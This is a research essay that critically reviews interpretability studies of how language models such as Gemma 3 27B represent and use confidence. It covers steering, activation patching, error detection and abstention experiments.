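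Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the rating instructions, which come later. Changing that hidden state should shift the rating in a particular direction if the model has already stored an evaluation there, but not if it computes its confidence only when asked.

Kumaran and colleagues used five interventions to test whether the model uses the signal. For steering, they averaged the hidden states of 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and, separately, of 25 rated "No chance", and used the difference between the averages as the steering vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence rose when they added the vector at the line break and fell when they subtracted it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final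 colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The answers stayed the same throughout, whereas in *The Confidence Manifold*, steering along a correctness direction changed the model's answers.

In a patching experiment, researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other trials, so the model had no information about which answer it was rating. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Restoring it at the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

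Noising tests whether a position is necessary. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, while the same intervention at the next token again had no effect.

Patching and noising can't rule out that the line break holds a copy of the answer, which the model evaluates later, so the researchers swapped hidden states between trials. When they replaced the line-break state in a trial with a high rating with the one from a trial with a low rating, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between trials with similar ratings controlled for the disruption caused by inserting a foreign state.

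Finally, they blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than the control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

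However, this is probably only one of several routes. With the longer prompt, 70% of the ratings changed when no later token could attend to the answer. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% still changed, far more than in the control. The researchers also regard the stored evaluation as the main route but not the only one.

The swaps are the best evidence that the stored information concerns confidence, but they don't show whether it is an evaluation of the answer or a signal of how familiar the subject is. A state from a low-confidence trial may carry a signal that the subject is obscure, which the model then uses to choose a low rating. A swap would transfer either kind of information. One could separate the two by swapping states between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The subject would stay the same, so familiarity with it could not explain a change in the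 rating.

The results show that Gemma evaluates an answer before it reaches the rating instructions. They don't establish the researchers' further conclusion that the model computes its confidence automatically while generating the answer, because the hidden states come from a second prompt, in which the model reads an answer it gave earlier. That prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it previously provided, which may cue it to evaluate the answer.

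Strong interventions can also push a network into states that it never reaches normally. In 95% of natural pairs of hidden states at the line break, the cosine similarity was at least 0.998. The weaker steering stayed within this range, but the stronger steering reduced the similarity to the original state to between 0.992 and 0.994. The paper describes all its interventions as staying within the natural range, which is incorrect for the stronger steering. But equally large changes at the next token had no effect, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the steering's effect.

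Most of the results held for Qwen2.5-7B and for two other question sets. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swaps worked at the line break, but noising had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the model's written reasoning, so it could probably still reach the final colon when the line break was noised.

### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the line break holds more information about stated confidence than token probabilities do. They summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the mean, minimum and variance, which together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the layer-40 hidden state at the line break raised this to 48%. These percentages depend on the fitting method. A differently tuned regression in the same study explained about 75% from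 the line break alone.

Verbal confidence therefore reflects much more than the probability of the tokens the model wrote. But those six summaries leave out the probabilities of answers the model didn't write. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.5, "Canberra" might have 0.45, or the other 0.5 might be spread over dozens of cities. A fairer comparison would include the entropy of the output at each token, the agreement among sampled answers, and P(True).

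Another result is harder to explain with a first-order account. The model computes the logits for the answer's first token at the colon just before the answer. If it based its confidence rating on those logits, interventions at that colon should change the rating. But steering, patching and noising at the colon had no effect on the rating, and the hidden state there explained only about 20% of the variance in stated confidence.

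Probes could also predict confidence from positions where interventions had no effect, such as the token after the line break. Such a signal can be a by-product of earlier computation that no later step uses. A scatter plot of hidden states from that position could separate confident from uncertain answers quite clearly, even though changing those states would not change the model's ratings.

### Recognising a wrong answer

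If the hidden state after an answer contains an evaluation of that answer, the evaluation should help the model detect its own mistakes. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N", and asked for a second answer. Gemma replied "Y" to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

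Token probability did no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48. The confidence rating reached 0.74, and a probe on the line break at layer 30 reached 0.96. Token probability's failure is better evidence for a second-order signal than the rejections are, because a first-order model would also reject its least probable answers. The probe's result shows that Gemma's verdict was largely settled before it was asked for one. But the probe predicts whether the model will say "N", and Gemma accepts most of its mistakes, so the 0.96 does not measure how well the probe detects errors.

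The paper also claims that the line break encodes whether the model knows enough to correct an error. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The confidence rating and the other scores from the model's output could not predict which new answers were right, but a probe on the line break could, with an AUROC of 0.614. This is a weak result. Simple features of the text, such as its length and the words it contained, predicted whether the second answer was right with an AUROC of 0.585, although possibly on a different set of questions.

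The probe did better in other tests, reaching 0.774 for Qwen2.5-7B and between 0.81 and 0.86 for Gemma when the researchers supplied the wrong answers. But in the Gemma test, the model could often correct the supplied answer by giving the one it would have given anyway. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting which questions Gemma can answer, without any information about how to fix a mistake.

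The interventions again point to the line break, but the last answer token also seems to matter. The researchers measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when the model's "Y" and "N" replies are unrelated to whether its answers are right. Corrupting the answer tokens reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Yet replacing only the line-break state with an average had almost no effect. Replacing only the last answer token's state at layer 27 gave a d′ of 0.82, and replacing both states gave 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping information, so the model can do this task without the line break if it still has the answer token.

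The patching result is also ambiguous. The restored state may contain an evaluation of the answer, or it may contain only the answer itself, "Sydney", which the model can then evaluate at a later position. Swapping states between trials, as in the study of confidence ratings, could distinguish these explanations.

### Uncertainty before the answer

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence that seems to count against a separate evaluation. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe used the last-layer hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. Kadavath and colleagues called this kind of estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know".

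Teplica and colleagues then removed the subject of a question, such as the name in "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", by setting its embeddings to zero. They restored hidden states one at a time and recorded the probability of the correct first token and the probe's output. If the same parts of the network produce both, a restoration that recovers half of one should recover about half of the other. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in the token probability in most cases. In another test, they switched off individual attention and feed-forward blocks. Changes in accuracy and in the probe's output matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variance explained was only 33%.

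They conclude that the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the uncertainty about it. This fits a first-order account, but we would expect the two to change together here anyway, because the probe reads the same hidden state from which the output layer computes the first token of the answer. An intervention that damages that state will often affect both. The probe's output can still differ from the answer's probability. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google".

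These findings are compatible with the model evaluating its answer later, because P(IK) concerns a question it hasn't answered yet. A model could have one signal for whether it is likely to know the answer and another for whether the answer it gave looks right. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the hidden state just before the answer didn't affect the later confidence rating, which supports this division. Researchers could test it within one model by training a P(IK) probe, recording confidence ratings for the same questions, and checking which interventions affect each.

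### Answering or abstaining

A confidence rating is still only something that a model writes when asked. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a decision that ought to depend on confidence, which is whether to answer at all. They turned a set of factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran four phases:

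1. The models chose an option, with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, after a correction for overconfidence, and separately asked for a verbal rating.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth choice, "5", for when no option seemed clearly correct.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it decided whether to answer or abstain.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

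In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-phase confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. This is useful evidence because the first phase had no option to abstain, so the earlier confidence can't just measure how attractive "5", the option to abstain, was. However, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option. Choosing "5" could therefore reflect a judgment that all four options were wrong rather than uncertainty.

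The steering experiment provides the causal evidence. For each question that Gemma had answered correctly, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a margin:

m = highest probability among options 1 to 4 − probability of "5"

The researchers took 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, and subtracted the average hidden state of the low-margin group from that of the high-margin group. They used the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They then added or subtracted this vector on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of these questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

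The effect is large, but the vector comes from output probabilities, which also determine abstention. Gemma always picked the most probable choice, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. The vector separates high values of m from low ones, and the experiment measures whether adding it changes the sign of m.

We can estimate how much of this would follow from the output layer alone by supposing that the researchers had taken the vector from the last hidden state, and ignoring the final normalisation. In the high-margin group, the average probabilities were 0.64 for the best option and 0.12 for "5". In the low-margin group, they were 0.29 and 0.27. If each option was best equally often, and the other three options shared the remaining probability equally, the vector would raise the log-odds of an option against "5" by about 0.55 on average.

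Without steering, the best option had an average probability of 0.37 and "5" had 0.25, a lead of log(0.37/0.25) = 0.39 in log-odds. Subtracting the vector once would turn this lead into a deficit of 0.16, so the model would choose "5" and abstain. This would happen even in a network whose only measure of confidence was its output.

The experiment steered the middle layers, with the strongest effect around layer 31 of 62, so the output layer's arithmetic does not guarantee the result. The result shows that a direction halfway through the network can control the choice between answering and abstaining on new questions. It doesn't show that this direction represents confidence, because the direction could equally represent a general tendency to choose "5".

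Three changes would strengthen the test. One is to build the vector from the first phase, where "5" was not available, and apply it in the second. Another is to compare high and low verbal ratings among questions with the same margin. The simplest is to move the abstention choice from "5" to another number. The vector should still work after that change only if it represents confidence rather than "5".

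Steering Gemma toward low confidence mostly made it abstain more often, with only a slight tendency to abstain on the questions it would get wrong. As steering moved from high to low confidence, the share of questions that Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, and accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. These figures imply that low-confidence steering removed about 68% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones.

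### What the mediation percentages mean

Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to study how steering changed abstention. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to confidence shifting between the real options and "5", and 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision (its policy). They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence.

The measure of redistribution is how much steering changes m. Since the sign of m determines whether the model abstains, this measure was bound to explain much of the effect, so the 67.1% is not independent evidence that an internal confidence signal caused the change.

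The policy measure overlaps with it. It records changes in how often the model abstains at a given probability of the best real option. Suppose that option stays at 0.35 while "5", the option to abstain, rises from 0.25 to 0.40 at the expense of the other options. The model now abstains although its confidence in the best real option is the same, so the analysis records a change in policy, even though the model still picks the most probable choice.

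The percentages also add up to more than 100%. The analysis found a remaining direct effect of −0.32, which is 39% of the total effect of −0.82 and brings the sum of the three parts to about 132%. The researchers note that effects in this kind of model don't sum exactly, so the percentages show at most which pathway was larger.

### Thresholds and verbal ratings

The fourth phase tested whether a model can combine its confidence with an instruction to abstain when that confidence is below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase affected abstention about as much as the threshold did. But it followed the instruction only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%.

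The study's main argument for a second-order signal is that verbal ratings helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the chosen option in the first phase. The correlation between the ratings and that probability was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

Two noisy measures of one quantity would give the same pattern. Readings from two poor thermometers in the same room can have a correlation of 0.4, and adding one to a prediction based on the other will improve it, even though both measure the same temperature. The output probabilities in the second phase determine whether the model abstains. The first-phase probabilities only approximate them, so a verbal rating could help by making up for the error. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with a second-order account but do not establish it.

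They also trained probes on Gemma's hidden state just before its answer in the first phase. These explained 58% of the variance in the probability of the chosen option and 39% of the variance in the verbal rating. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and it did not help predict abstention once the two confidence measures were accounted for. Gemma therefore seems to abstain based on its confidence rather than on a separate internal signal of whether it is right. We would expect it to give a wrong answer such as "Sydney" if it were as confident in that answer as in its correct ones.
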